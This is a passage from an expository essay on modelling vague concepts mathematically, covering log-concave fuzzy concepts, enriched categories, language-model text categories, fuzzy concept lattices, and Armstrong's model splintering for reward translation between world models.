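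The proof is short if we assume the exponential functions. Take two points with $0 < C(y) < C(x)$, and let $c = C(y)/C(x)$. Add an extra dimension $s$ that runs from 0 at $y$ to 1 at $x$, and multiply $C$ by $c^s$. The product is now $C(y)$ at both ends. Since it has to be quasi-concave, it cannot be lower in between, so

$$C\big(px+(1-p)y\big)\,c^{p} \ge C(y).$$

Dividing by $c^p$ gives $C(px+(1-p)y) \ge C(x)^p C(y)^{1-p}$, which is log-concavity.

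The theorem depends on combining degrees by multiplication. If we combine concepts on different dimensions with the minimum instead, quasi-concave functions stay quasi-concave. The cases where $\min\{C(x), D(y)\} \ge t$ are exactly those where both degrees are at least $t$, and these form a convex region whenever the two separate cuts are convex. Tull therefore proves that log-concavity is the weakest workable condition on the assumption that degrees multiply. Experiments are needed to determine whether people's degrees of membership do multiply.

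Tull has a good mathematical reason for multiplying, because he builds his category out of probability theory, where independent probabilities multiply. Its arrows are *channels*. A channel $f$ from $X$ to $Y$ sends each point of $X$ to a probability distribution over $Y$ whose total may be less than 1. Write $f(x,A)$ for the probability that $x$ ends up in the region $A$. The channel is log-concave if

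$$f\big(px+(1-p)y,\; pA+(1-p)B\big) \ge f(x,A)^p f(y,B)^{1-p}$$

for all convex regions $A$ and $B$, where $pA+(1-p)B$ contains every mixture of a point of $A$ with a point of $B$. It takes some work to show that these channels compose, and Tull extends a known inequality about integrals, the Prékopa–Leindler inequality, to do it.

A channel carries a concept on $Y$ back to a concept on $X$ by averaging:

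$$(C \circ f)(x) = \int_Y C(y)\, df(x)(y).$$

Suppose that a camera measures seat heights with a normally distributed error of 5 centimetres, and that the ideal height is exactly 45, with a spread of 10. Averaging over the error turns the concept into

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2+5^2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(h-45)^2}{2(10^2+5^2)}\right).$$

At 45 centimetres the degree drops from 1 to 0.89, and at 25 it rises from 0.14 to 0.18. The result is still log-concave, and an agent with a poor camera can use it. But the 0.89 comes from the poor camera rather than anything doubtful about the chair, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

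By a second theorem, these channels are also the largest choice. The theorem covers any collection of probabilistic channels between suitable convex spaces, including $[0,1]$, that is closed under composing channels and placing them side by side. If the collection's concepts include all the sharp convex ones and are all log-concave, then every channel in it is log-concave. Suitable spaces satisfy a technical measurability condition, which Tull conjectures holds for all normed spaces. Neither theorem uses evidence about people. They determine which functions a modeller can still use after accepting Gärdenfors's betweenness and the multiplication of degrees.

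### Learning concepts from pictures

In *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023) had a computer learn concepts of this kind. They generated 3,000 training images, each showing one coloured shape on a black background. The images varied in colour, shape, size and vertical position, with three options for each, and each image had four labels, such as *blue, small, circle, top*. A neural network compressed each image to a short list of numbers, with one dimension set aside for each of the four domains. Each label was represented by a bell curve along its domain's dimension, and training adjusted the curve's centre and width. A second network was trained to redraw the image from the numbers.

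The system named a new image by picking the labels whose curves lay closest to the image's own. On a development set of 300 images, it labelled colour and shape correctly every time, and size and position correctly more than 98% of the time. Accuracy on a separate test set was similarly high. When the researchers moved a point gradually along the shape dimension, the second network drew figures somewhere between a triangle and a circle. With a wider range of colours, the system put them in the order blue, indigo, violet, red, orange, yellow, green, although it had not been given the order of the rainbow.

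Tull and colleagues, who describe this classification task as trivial for computer vision, used it to check that the learned concepts were usable. They also told the system which domains existed and which domain each label belonged to. The experiment is a limited test of graded concepts because each image had exactly one correct label per domain and nobody compared the curves with human judgements of borderline cases. Tull and colleagues acknowledge that the framework needs substantial further work before it can handle data from a psychology laboratory.

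They built a second version using the mathematics of quantum theory, representing an image as a quantum state and a concept as a measurement on that state. When simulated on an ordinary computer, this version was about as accurate as the first. But its concepts need not respect betweenness. In one of their examples, two states each fit a concept to degree 0.25, and a state between them fits it to degree 0.

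### What a degree of 0.32 means

The stump's degree of 0.32 depends on our guess of 20 centimetres for the spread of backrests. With a spread of 15 centimetres the degree is 0.14, and with 25 it is 0.49. Measuring the degree from yes-or-no answers, with a margin of three percentage points, would require asking more than 900 people. Even then, the result would hold only for that group and that month, since McCloskey and Glucksberg's students often changed their own answers on cases like this.

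Lewis and Lawry give the number a definite meaning. As in Hampton's Threshold Model, a concept applies to $x$ if its distance $d(x,P)$ from the prototypes $P$ is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$, but here speakers are unsure where the threshold is. The degree of membership is the probability that the threshold is large enough,

$$\mu(x) = \Pr\big(d(x,P) \le \varepsilon\big).$$

On this view, the concept is sharp, and the degree describes a speaker's uncertainty about its threshold. If the threshold for chairs is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 60 centimetres, something 30 centimetres from the nearest prototype is a chair to degree 0.5.

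This explains much about how degrees combine. If two concepts have thresholds that rise and fall together, the probability that both apply is the smaller of the two degrees, so the minimum rule is correct. If the thresholds are independent, the degrees multiply. For an object that is a chair to degree 0.5, "a chair and a chair" also gets 0.5 because it involves the same threshold twice, while "a chair and not a chair" gets 0 because no threshold makes both true. However, the separate degrees are no longer enough to calculate a combined degree, since one must also know how the thresholds are related. Overextension also remains unexplained, because two conditions together are never more probable than either one alone.

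A modeller might try to avoid false precision by relying only on comparisons, for example that a stump is more of a chair than a doll's chair is. In our example, this ranking holds for any seat spread from 5 to 15 centimetres and any backrest spread from 15 to 25. Comparisons are enough for quasi-concavity, because relabelling the degrees without changing their order leaves the family of cuts unchanged. They are not enough for log-concavity. Tull's function $D(y) = (y^2+1)/2$ ranks the points between 0 and 1 exactly as the function $y$ does, yet $y$ is log-concave and $D$ is not. Two speakers could therefore agree about every comparison while only one of them had a legitimate concept. Tull's framework thus depends on the exact degrees, which cannot be determined from the psychological data.

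Degrees also do not get rid of sharp boundaries. In the chair example, a seat height of 40 centimetres gets a degree of exactly 1, while one of 39.9 gets 0.99995. Nobody draws that line when using the word "chair". If we shrink the ideal range to a single point, only one exact pair of measurements makes something fully a chair, and almost every kitchen chair falls slightly short. This is the same higher-order vagueness that was a problem for the three-way division into "yes", "no" and "unsettled".

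Zadeh later proposed making the degrees fuzzy as well. The stump's degree might then lie between 0.14 and 0.49, but those limits come from spreads of exactly 15 and 25 centimetres, and the way people use "chair" doesn't determine those numbers either. Defenders usually reply that the exact numbers belong to the model and not to the concept, just as a map has to draw a coastline somewhere although the tide moves it. I think that defence is hard to fault when a psychologist is describing people's judgements and uses only results that hold under reasonable changes to the numbers. But a program that has to act on the degrees has the same trouble with cutoffs as the dealer loading his truck, whatever the numbers were meant to represent.

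### Concepts in several pieces

If two things belong to a log-concave concept to degree 1, so does everything on the line between them. Some concepts do not fit this pattern, such as the *twike*, which Tull and colleagues invented to mean anything that is either a red circle or a blue square. A convex concept that fully includes both must also include purple shapes with rounded corners. The quantum version learned to recognize twikes without error on the test images, but only after the researchers linked its colour and shape components. They leave open whether the bell-curve version could learn twikes easily.

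"Sport" may be a natural example. If competition is one axis and physical effort the other, each running from 0 to 1, chess is at $(1,0)$ and hiking at $(0,1)$. If the concept is convex, anyone who fully accepts both as sports must also accept whatever is at $(0.5, 0.5)$, which might be hurrying to get a seat on a crowded train. Adding dimensions could move that activity off the line between chess and hiking, but something else might lie on that line.

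Tull mentions a weaker condition, due to Lucas Bechberger and Kai-Uwe Kühnberger, that replaces convex regions with *star-shaped* ones. A region is star-shaped if it has a centre from which a straight line to any other point of the region stays inside. With tennis at $(1,1)$ as the centre, the lines to chess and hiking form an L-shaped region that leaves out the train passengers. But two star-shaped regions with different centres can overlap in separate pieces, so combining two such concepts with "and" may give a region that is not star-shaped.

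Negation causes a similar problem because, as Tull and colleagues note, the region outside a convex region is generally not convex. A doll's chair with a seat 6 centimetres high and a giant sculpture of a chair with a seat at 84 centimetres both count as "not a chair", but a kitchen chair at 45 centimetres lies halfway between them. The region for "not a chair" is therefore not convex, so it does not qualify as a concept.

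Convexity also depends on the choice of dimensions. Suppose a person's weight is healthy if their body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is between 18.5 and 25. Someone 1.5 metres tall who weighs 56.25 kilograms and someone 1.9 metres tall who weighs 90.25 kilograms are both exactly at the upper limit. Halfway between them is a person 1.7 metres tall who weighs 73.25 kilograms, whose index is about 25.3, which is over the limit. So the concept is not convex if the dimensions are height and weight, but it is if they are height and body mass index. Doctors know to use the second pair because somebody has already worked out the formula, but there is no agreed list of dimensions to start from for *human*.

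## Enriched categories: replacing arrows with degrees

A modeller who cannot list the dimensions of *human* may still be able to judge how closely one case resembles another. An *enriched category* uses such comparisons, relating any two objects by a single value, such as a distance or a degree, instead of the set of arrows in an ordinary category.

Something has to take the place of composition, so the values must come from an ordered scale with a rule $\otimes$ for combining two of them and a neutral value $e$ that changes nothing when combined. Write $C(a,b)$ for the value from $a$ to $b$. The definition then requires

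$$e \le C(a,a), \qquad C(a,b)\otimes C(b,c) \le C(a,c).$$

The first condition replaces identity arrows. The second replaces composition and requires the direct link from $a$ to $c$ to be at least as strong as the combined links through $b$.

The mathematician F. William Lawvere pointed out in 1973 that distances fit this definition. The scale runs from 0 to infinity, a smaller distance counts as a stronger link, the rule is addition and the neutral value is 0. The composition law then becomes the triangle inequality,

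$$d(a,b)+d(b,c) \ge d(a,c).$$

These distances can differ by direction, as walking times do on a hill.

Degrees from 0 to 1 also work, with multiplication as the rule for combining them and 1 as the neutral value. In *An Enriched Category Theory of Language*, Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos (2021) convert degrees to distances by taking $-\ln$ of each degree, which turns products into sums. A degree of 1 becomes a distance of 0, and a degree of 0 becomes an infinite distance. If the scale contains only the degrees 0 and 1, the two conditions describe a reflexive and transitive relation. Transitivity is why the dining chair ended up resembling the board.

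### A hundred steps at 0.99

In the carpenter's series, $x_0$ is the dining chair and $x_{100}$ is the bare board. Suppose neighbours in the series are similar to degree 0.99. The composition law then sets a minimum similarity between objects further apart, which depends on the rule for combining degrees. The Łukasiewicz rule adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, replacing any negative result with 0.

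| Rule | Guaranteed after 2 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Multiplication | 0.9801 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the minimum rule, the chair and the board must be at least as similar as two neighbours, because the relation "similar to degree $t$ or more" is transitive for any threshold $t$. The old collapse therefore recurs at every threshold. Under the other two rules, resemblance can decrease, but under multiplication it never reaches zero, because a product of positive numbers is positive.

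The choice of rule also affects which degrees of similarity are allowed. Suppose similarity drops by a hundredth with every step, so that $x_i$ and $x_j$ are similar to degree $1-|i-j|/100$. These degrees satisfy the law under the Łukasiewicz rule but not under multiplication, because objects two steps apart are similar to degree 0.98 and the law requires at least $0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.9801$.

Putting degrees on the links partly solves the problem of headlights, which people call lamps but not furniture. Suppose a headlight is a lamp to degree 0.8, and a lamp is furniture to degree 0.8. A headlight must then be furniture to a degree of at least 0.8 under the minimum rule, 0.64 under multiplication and 0.6 under the Łukasiewicz rule. The last two figures are lower than the degree of either link, but people say that a headlight is not furniture at all. Multiplication allows a degree of 0 only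 if one of the two links is already 0. The Łukasiewicz rule allows it if the two degrees add up to 1 or less, but if a headlight is a lamp to degree 0.8, a lamp can then be furniture only to degree 0.2 or less, which is low.

### Concepts as enriched functors

An *enriched functor* is a function $f$ between enriched categories that never weakens a link, so that $C(x,y) \le D(f(x),f(y))$. For a concept, $D$ is the interval from 0 to 1, and $f(x)$ is the degree to which $x$ falls under the concept. The link from one degree $a$ to another degree $b$ is the largest $r$ for which $r \otimes a \le b$. Under multiplication this is $b/a$ when $b$ is smaller than $a$, and 1 otherwise. The condition on $f$ then becomes

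$$f(x)\otimes C(x,y) \le f(y).$$

Kent (2018), in *Enriched Interpretation*, defines a graded predicate by an inequality. For the predicate "chair", the inequality requires $y$ to be a chair at least to the degree obtained by combining the degree to which $x$ is a chair with the degree to which $y$ resembles $x$. This is a form of tolerance that weakens as the resemblance does.

Let the dining chair have $f(x_0)=1$. The board must then be a chair to at least the degree in the last column of the table, which is 0.99 under the minimum rule. Under that rule, if any object in the series gets less than 0.99, all the objects get the same degree. To see why, suppose $f(x_i)=v$ with $v$ below 0.99. The inequality requires $\min(v, 0.99) \le f(x_{i+1})$, so the next object cannot get less than $v$. Swapping the two objects in the inequality shows that the next object cannot get more than $v$ either.

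Under multiplication, the board is still a chair to degree 0.37, a little more than the 0.32 that the bell curves gave the tree stump. To bring the board down to 0.01, the modeller would have to lower the similarity of neighbours to about 0.955. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, the condition on $f$ says that

$$f(x)-f(y) \le 1-C(x,y),$$

which is a Lipschitz condition with $1-C(x,y)$ as the distance. With neighbours at 0.99, it permits exactly one concept that gives the chair 1 and the board 0, namely the map that loses a hundredth at every step.

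The objects and the 0.99 were the same each time, so whether the sorites paradox returns depends on the choice of rule, not on enrichment alone. We can rule out the minimum by observation, since neighbours in the series look almost identical and the two ends plainly do not. Choosing between the other two rules is harder. If neighbours are similar to degree 0.99, a similarity of 0.55 between $x_0$ and $x_{50}$ would be too low under multiplication but acceptable under the Łukasiewicz rule. Using this test would require ratings accurate to a few hundredths over long distances and much more accurate between neighbours. It would also require assuming that people's ratings lie on the scale that the rule requires.

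### The Yoneda lemma

A category describes an object only through its arrows. In an ordinary category, each object $x$ gives a functor $\hom(x,-)$, which sends an object $y$ to the set of arrows from $x$ to $y$. The *Yoneda lemma* states that for any functor $F$ from the category to **Set**, the natural transformations from $\hom(x,-)$ to $F$ correspond one to one with the elements of $F(x)$. It follows that two objects with the same pattern of arrows are isomorphic, meaning that there is an arrow each way between them and composing the two in either order gives an identity arrow.

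In the enriched version, the pattern of an object $x$ is the function $h^x(y) = C(x,y)$. The degree to which one concept $f$ is included in another concept $g$ is the worst case over all objects,

$$\widehat{C}(f,g)=\inf_{c}\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{g(c)}{f(c)}\right),$$

where the fraction assumes that degrees multiply and a zero denominator counts as no obstacle. The enriched Yoneda lemma, which Bradley and colleagues prove for this case, is

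$$\widehat{C}(h^x,f)=f(x).$$

The proof has two steps. At $c=x$ the denominator is $h^x(x)=1$, so the worst case is at most $f(x)$. At any other object, the fraction is at least $f(x)$ by the functor condition $f(x)\,C(x,c) \le f(c)$.

If $x$ is the dining chair, $h^x$ is the concept "resembles this dining chair", with the chair as its prototype. By the lemma, this concept is included in *furniture* to exactly the degree that the dining chair is furniture. A modeller therefore only has to check the prototype's degree of membership in *furniture* to find out how far resemblance to the prototype guarantees membership.

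The pattern contains only the relations the modeller chose. If similarity compares proportions and ignores size, a kitchen chair and an exact miniature of it are similar to degree 1 in both directions. They are therefore isomorphic, so nothing else in the category distinguishes them.

### A category of texts

Bradley and colleagues developed this machinery to describe language, in response to the success of language models, which learn to continue texts sensibly from text alone. Their objects are expressions, and the degree from $x$ to $y$ is the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ that $y$ extends $x$. In their illustration, the degree from "red" is 0.02 to "red firetruck", 0.00001 to "red idea", and 0 to "blue sky", because "blue sky" does not contain "red". They propose that the meaning of an expression $x$ is its whole pattern $h^x$, meaning all the texts that contain it, with their probabilities.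 The construction takes no grammar or dictionary as input.

Patterns can be combined in ways that texts cannot. For "red or blue", each text gets the larger of its two degrees, and for "red and blue" the smaller. One pattern can also imply another, depending on context. In the version without degrees, "red" implies "blue" in the context of "French flag" if every text that contains both "French flag" and "red" also contains "blue". The implication fails in the context of "ruby".

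The version with degrees still takes the worst case over all texts, so a single possible text that mentions a French flag and red but not blue, such as "The French flag has a red stripe", lowers the degree to 0. As a result, most implications that people would call nearly true come out as completely false.

Synonyms are another problem, and here the Yoneda lemma itself causes the trouble. A consequence of the lemma is that

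$$\widehat{C}(h^x,h^y)=C(y,x),$$

so two patterns are related exactly as the two expressions were. Neither "couch" nor "sofa" contains the other, which means that the degree between them is 0 both ways. The degree between their meanings is then also 0. This sits badly with the distributional hypothesis, which Bradley and colleagues cite as a motivation and which holds that expressions with similar distributions have similar meanings. A modeller could compare the contexts in which the two words appear, leaving out the words themselves, but that would be an additional construction.

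Bradley and Vigneaux (2025), in *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models*, obtain the degrees from an actual language model. The model gives a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. The degree from one text to a longer text that begins with it is the product of the probabilities of the added tokens. All other pairs of distinct texts get 0. Unlike the 2021 definition, this one covers only continuations to the right, and it includes an end-of-text marker and a maximum length. These details let them prove that, for any unfinished text, the degrees of its possible final outputs add up to 1.

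They then calculate the category's *magnitude*, a number that generalizes the size of a set. One makes a matrix with the entry $\pi(y\mid x)^t$ for each pair of texts, where $t$ stretches or shrinks all the distances, inverts the matrix and adds up the entries of the inverse. For a language model the result is

$$(t-1)\sum_x H_t(p_x) + N, \qquad H_t(p)=\frac{1-\sum_i p_i^t}{t-1}.$$

The sum runs over every text that the model can still extend, $p_x$ is the distribution of the next token after $x$, and $N$ is the number of possible outputs. $H_t$ is a kind of entropy that is 0 when one token has probability 1 and largest when all tokens are equally likely. For a model that produces one of three outputs in a single step, the magnitude at $t=2$ is 3 if one output has probability 1, and about 3.67 if all three are equally likely.

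Magnitude therefore measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over what comes next, which has little to do with vagueness. A model may divide the probability between "and" and "with" after "She sat down on the beanbag", though neither continuation depends on whether a beanbag is a chair. Bradley and Vigneaux also note that magnitude treats all texts equally, however improbable they are. They conjecture that the higher groups of a related invariant, magnitude homology, vanish for these categories.

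*Transparent Semantic Spaces* (2025) applies the same construction to word embeddings to make them explainable. It uses the Yoneda embedding to represent a word by its probabilities of leading to other expressions in a text.

### Tables of things and attributes

The degrees in a category of texts describe how people talk about chairs, while a table of objects and their attributes describes the chairs more directly. *Formal concept analysis* starts with a table that records, yes or no, whether each object has each attribute. It defines a concept as a set of objects paired with a set of attributes, where the objects are exactly those that have all the attributes and the attributes are exactly those that all the objects share. These concepts form a hierarchy called a concept lattice.

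Kent, who also worked on ologs with Spivak, replaces the yes-or-no entries with degrees. The degrees in this table are invented.

| Object | Holds a seated adult | Has a backrest | Stands on legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen chair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tree stump | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Beanbag | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Doll's chair | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A concept can now require attributes to different degrees. For example, it might require "holds a seated adult" to degree 1 and "has a backrest" to degree 0.5. Kent scores an object on each requirement and takes the lowest score. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, an object that has an attribute to degree $a$ meets a requirement of degree $r$ to degree $\min(1,\,1-r+a)$. The kitchen chair gets 1, the beanbag 0.8, the stump 0.5 and the doll's chair 0.

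The result here also depends on the rule. Under multiplication, an object meets a requirement to degree $\min(1, a/r)$, so the stump gets 0 for its missing backrest, even though the concept only half requires one.

Kent's definition also requires the reverse calculation, from members to attributes. With the Łukasiewicz figures, "stands on legs" joins the description to degree 0.2, because the beanbag has no legs but belongs to degree 0.8. Repeating the calculation with this third requirement doesn't change the memberships, so the memberships and the description now match exactly. The legs requirement comes from the four objects in the table, not from the original description, and adding a legless armchair that has the other two attributes to degree 1 would remove it.

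A modeller who wants to end up with yes-or-no entries could pick a cutoff and convert the table. Gastaldi, Jarvis and colleagues (2026), in *Projective metric geometry of tropical nuclei*, find no meaningful structure in the result of doing this directly. They propose a conversion that depends on where one stands among the graded concepts. Their table $M$ contains arbitrary real numbers, and a graded concept is a matched pair of functions, $f$ on the rows and $g$ on the columns, for which the gap

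$$\delta(c,d)=M(c,d)-f(c)-g(d)$$

is never negative and is zero at least once in every row and column. They prove that each positive gap equals the exact distance from this concept to the nearest concept at which that gap would be zero. Now fix a cutoff and write "yes" wherever the gap is no larger than the cutoff. The result is an ordinary table with an ordinary concept lattice.

As the cutoff rises, the lattices form a finite tower. In an example table with three rows and four columns, four entries are "yes" from the start, a fifth becomes "yes" at 0.5 and a sixth at 1.3. The sequence of tables depends only on the order of the gaps, so small errors in the numbers don't affect it unless they change that order. This is a more careful way of turning degrees into answers than the furniture dealer's cutoff of 0.5. But the modeller still has to choose both the starting concept and the cutoff,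 and the theorems don't determine which choices fit the word "chair".

Kent's wider aim was to extend *rough set theory*. When an observer cannot tell some objects apart, this theory describes a set by the objects that definitely belong to it and those that possibly do. *Rough concepts* (Conradie, Frittella and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to concept lattices. It also uses the term "enriched" tables, but in the main part of the paper this means tables with extra yes-or-no relations rather than degrees.

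One such relation might be "the dealer has evidence that this object has this feature". The *certified members* of a concept are then the objects for which the dealer has evidence of every feature in the concept's description. The *potential members* are the objects that have every feature that the dealer has evidence of in all the members, since an object that lacks one of these features cannot be a member.

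Conradie and colleagues use a similar pair of relations for the sorites paradox. If $x_i$ is definitely a chair and $x_{i+1}$ is similar to it, then $x_{i+1}$ is loosely a chair. The argument stops after one step, because each step requires definite membership but establishes only loose membership. This answer needs no numbers, but it draws sharp lines around both the definite members and the loose ones, so higher-order vagueness remains a problem. Conradie and colleagues also sketch a version with many truth values, using a type of scale on which "and" takes the minimum when the values run from 0 to 1.

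### Arrows that carry a degree

Enriching a category over a numerical scale replaces the arrows from one object to another with a single value. This leaves no separate routes to compare, so we can no longer state that a chair's sitting height is the height of its seat.

Syropoulos (2014), in *Fuzzy Categories*, keeps the arrows and attaches a plausibility degree to each. Two objects can have several arrows between them with different degrees, and a composite arrow gets the smallest degree among its parts. So "has as seat" and "has as height" remain separate arrows with a composite of their own. But under the minimum rule, a chain of 100 arrows of degree 0.99 also has degree 0.99, so length alone doesn't make a chain less plausible.

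Syropoulos also grades commuting diagrams. Two routes commute strongly if they have the same effect and the same degree. If they have the same effect but different degrees, they commute to the lower degree. Both cases require the same effect, so the grading does not help with the chair whose seat has sunk from the catalogue's 45 centimetres to 44.8, because the two routes still give different numbers, however plausible the arrows are.

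The definition needs repair before it can include enriched categories. Syropoulos gives the example of a set with a single arrow from each element to every other, where the arrows' degrees obey the composition law. Suppose that a chair resembles a stool to degree 0.5 and the stool resembles the chair to degree 0.5. By his definition, the round trip from the chair back to itself has degree exactly 0.5. But the only arrow from the chair to itself is the identity, which has degree 1. An earlier definition by Alexander Šostak, which Syropoulos quotes, avoids this conflict by requiring the composite's degree to be *at least* the combination of the two arrows' degrees. Syropoulos calls his text work in progress and leaves fuzzy functors for later, so he has not yet defined what it would mean for a concept to preserve the graded arrows.

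### Where the degrees and the objects come from

All of these constructions take the degrees as given. For texts, a language model can supply them, though a different model would give different ones. For chairs or humans, a modeller has to get them from people or from measurements. A fuzzy set on the carpenter's series needs 101 degrees, one for each object, while a table of similarities needs 5,050, one for each pair, even if similarity is the same in both directions. If people supply the similarities, their answers may not obey the composition law, and the modeller then has to overrule some of them.

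The objects also have to be specified before degrees can be assigned. Kent begins with a set of things and a set of attributes, and Bradley and Vigneaux fix the tokens and the maximum length of a text. The leg brace that lets its wearer sit down with nothing underneath is not in the table of chairs until someone adds a row for it. If that person judges it similar to a kitchen chair to degree 0.6, the functor condition makes it a chair to at least degree 0.6 under all three rules. But the category cannot produce the initial 0.6, which has to come from that person's judgement.

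A category of texts accommodates unforeseen cases more easily, because every string of tokens up to the maximum length is already an object, including "The chair vanished and then came back." A language model assigns that sentence a probability, but the probability does not determine whether the thing that vanished was a chair.

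## Carrying a concept from one model of the world to another

Adding the leg brace to a table that lists chairs takes one new row. A learning agent will sometimes change the columns as well. It may first describe the world in terms of chairs and people, and later in terms of seat angles, voices and brain activity. An instruction to protect humans, written in the old terms, then has to be translated into the new ones.

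### When features come apart

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this problem *model splintering*. People build a concept around features that usually occur together, and a better or wider model includes cases where those features don't. One of his examples is honour, which has covered reputation, chastity, noble conduct and readiness for revenge, although most people in an honour culture would have felt the word named a single thing. If Homer had programmed a machine to increase people's honour, it would now be unclear which of these the machine should increase.

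He makes the idea more exact with a toy example borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a factory, every red object is a smooth cube that stays dark at night, and every blue object is a furry egg that glows. An agent that records only colour gets a reward $R$ equal to the number of red objects. It then moves to a new model that also records texture, shape and glow. Let $q$ send each familiar environment in the new model to the old environment it corresponds to. A *refactoring* of $R$ is a reward $R^*$ on the new model such that

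$$R^*(e) = R(q(e))$$

for every familiar environment $e$. Counting red objects is a refactoring, and so is counting smooth objects or counting cubes, because in the factory these numbers are always equal. When a furry red cube arrives, the colour count goes up and the texture count does not.

Disagreement of this kind is too easy to produce, since "count every red object except this one" also matches all past cases. Armstrong therefore considers only *natural* refactorings, roughly those with a simple definition in terms of the new features, and says that the reward splinters when two of them disagree. Adding features does not always cause splintering. If the new model only divides red into "red" and "reddish purple", and all the cubes are one or the other, the natural refactorings still agree.

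Natural refactorings do not always compose, which should worry a category theorist. Suppose the agent takes its colour-only model out of the factory into a world where shape and colour vary independently. The natural reward there is still the number of red objects, and it remains so if the agent then adds shape to its model. But an agent that goes directly from the factory to the final model has two natural choices, because its old reward might have been the number of cubes all along. The two-step route hides this ambiguity, so Armstrong concludes that an agent should check for splintering against the model in which it was trained rather than its latest one. When it finds some, it should become more cautious or ask a human.

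In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the host asked whether physicists could have reformed Newtonian concepts in many different ways to fit relativity. Armstrong thought not, and added that an old concept may have one real successor or several.

### Generalised models

To study these transitions, Armstrong needed a single format for models as different as the gas laws and a list of moral rules. He gave it in *Generalised models as a category*, where a model is a triple

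$$M = (F, E, Q).$$

$F$ is a set of *features*, each with a name and a set of possible values. A *world* is any selection from these values. A feature may take several values in a world, or none, so a world can represent the beanbag's many sitting heights and the stump's missing backrest. $E$ is the set of *environments*, the worlds that the model covers. $Q$ is a partial probability distribution on $E$. It may leave some sets of environments without a probability, and its total need not be 1.

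An arrow from $M_0$ to $M_1$ is a relation $r$ that links environments of one model to environments of the other. For a set $A$ of old environments, let $r(A)$ be the set of all new environments linked to something in $A$, and let $r^{-1}(B)$ be the corresponding set for a set $B$ of new environments. The relation counts as a morphism if, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$Q_0(A) \le Q_1(r(A)), \qquad Q_1(B) \le Q_0(r^{-1}(B)),$$

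or both sides of an inequality are undefined. Armstrong pictures probability flowing along the links. Whatever flows out of $A$ must end up in $r(A)$, which may also receive some from elsewhere. Morphisms compose because the inequalities can be chained. If $p$ is a morphism from $M_1$ to $M_2$, then $Q_0(A) \le Q_1(r(A)) \le Q_2(p(r(A)))$, and the same works in reverse.

A set $A$ is *stable* if following the links forward and then back leads to $A$ again, so that $r^{-1}(r(A)) = A$. The two inequalities then give

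$$Q_0(A) \le Q_1(r(A)) \le Q_0(r^{-1}(r(A))) = Q_0(A),$$

so the old and new probabilities are equal. A morphism therefore preserves the probability of everything that the translation keeps separate.

### A caller who may or may not be human

Suppose a software agent answers a help line and has instructions to help humans. Its old model has one feature, "human?", and two environments. In $h$ the caller is human, and in $n$ the caller is not, which in practice means the call is a recorded message. Let $Q_0(h) = 0.9$ and $Q_0(n) = 0.1$.

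The new model has the features "biological human?" and "emulated human?", where an emulated human is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain. Each feature can be yes or no, which makes four values and so $2^4 = 16$ worlds. The modeller keeps three of them as environments: biological human ($b$), emulated human ($e$) and neither ($m$). One of the 13 discarded worlds contains a caller who is both, perhaps someone with half their brain replaced by electronics, so this model will eventually need replacing too.

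The links from $h$ to $b$ and from $n$ to $m$ are uncontroversial. The modeller has four options for $e$.

| Old environments linked to $e$ | What the inequalities require |
|---|---|
| Human only | $Q_1(b)+Q_1(e)=0.9$ and $Q_1(m)=0.1$ |
| Not human only | $Q_1(b)=0.9$ and $Q_1(e)+Q_1(m)=0.1$ |
| Both | $Q_1(b)\le 0.9$, $Q_1(m)\le 0.1$ and a total of 1 |
| Neither | $Q_1(b)=0.9$, $Q_1(e)=0$ and $Q_1(m)=0.1$ |

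In the top row, $\{h\}$ is a stable set, so biological and emulated humans together must have probability 0.9. The relation does not determine how the 0.9 is split between the two. Those who used to call might all have been biological or all emulated.

The inequalities can sometimes rule out a row. Suppose old recordings show that 85% of callers were biological, 7% emulated and 8% neither. Only the third row fits these numbers, which would mean that the old model had classified some emulated callers as human and others as not human. That split would reflect how the old classifier worked, perhaps by tone of voice, and would be a poor reason for helping some emulated people and not others.

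If no emulated human has ever called, $Q_1(e)$ is 0 and all four rows satisfy the inequalities. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for each human it helps, then helping an emulated caller earns it 1 under the first relation and 0 under the second. The third relation supports both answers, and the fourth supports neither. The conditions on a morphism therefore allow every answer in the situation Waismann worried about, where a case is possible but has never come up.

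### Problems with the arrows

Armstrong proved that every morphism between finite models has an *underlying model*, which combines the features of both models and assigns a probability $Q_r$ to each linked pair of worlds, so that summing over the pairs gives back $Q_0$ and $Q_1$. With the old recordings and the third relation, $Q_r$ assigns 0.85 to the pair $(h, b)$, 0.05 to $(h, e)$, 0.02 to $(n, e)$ and 0.08 to $(n, m)$. These are the only possible values here, but $Q_r$ is not unique in general. For example, if each model has two equally likely worlds and the relation links every old world to every new one, the old world might determine the new one, or the two might be independent.

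In May 2022 a category theorist published an analysis of Armstrong's category that traced this looseness to a mismatch in its design. Within a model, $Q$ lets features depend on one another approximately, as smoking and cancer do, but a relation between models either holds or doesn't hold for each pair of worlds. Many different probabilistic connections are therefore compatible with the same relation. The theorist tentatively suggested replacing relations with joint distributions like $Q_r$ as the arrows, provided that the two original distributions can be recovered from them.

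On this proposal, an emulated caller corresponds to "human" with probability $0.05/0.07$, or about 0.71, and the link has a degree. Joint distributions can also be chained. If $P$ connects the first model to the second and $P'$ connects the second to the third, one can set

$$P''(x,z) = \sum_y \frac{P(x,y)\,P'(y,z)}{Q_1(y)},$$

leaving out any $y$ of probability 0. This assumes that $x$ tells us nothing more about $z$ once we know $y$. The examiner pointed out another difficulty, which is that recovering the original distributions means summing over the other model's features, and a partially defined distribution may not allow that. The proposal does not help with unforeseen cases either. If no emulated human has ever called, the 0.71 becomes 0 divided by 0.

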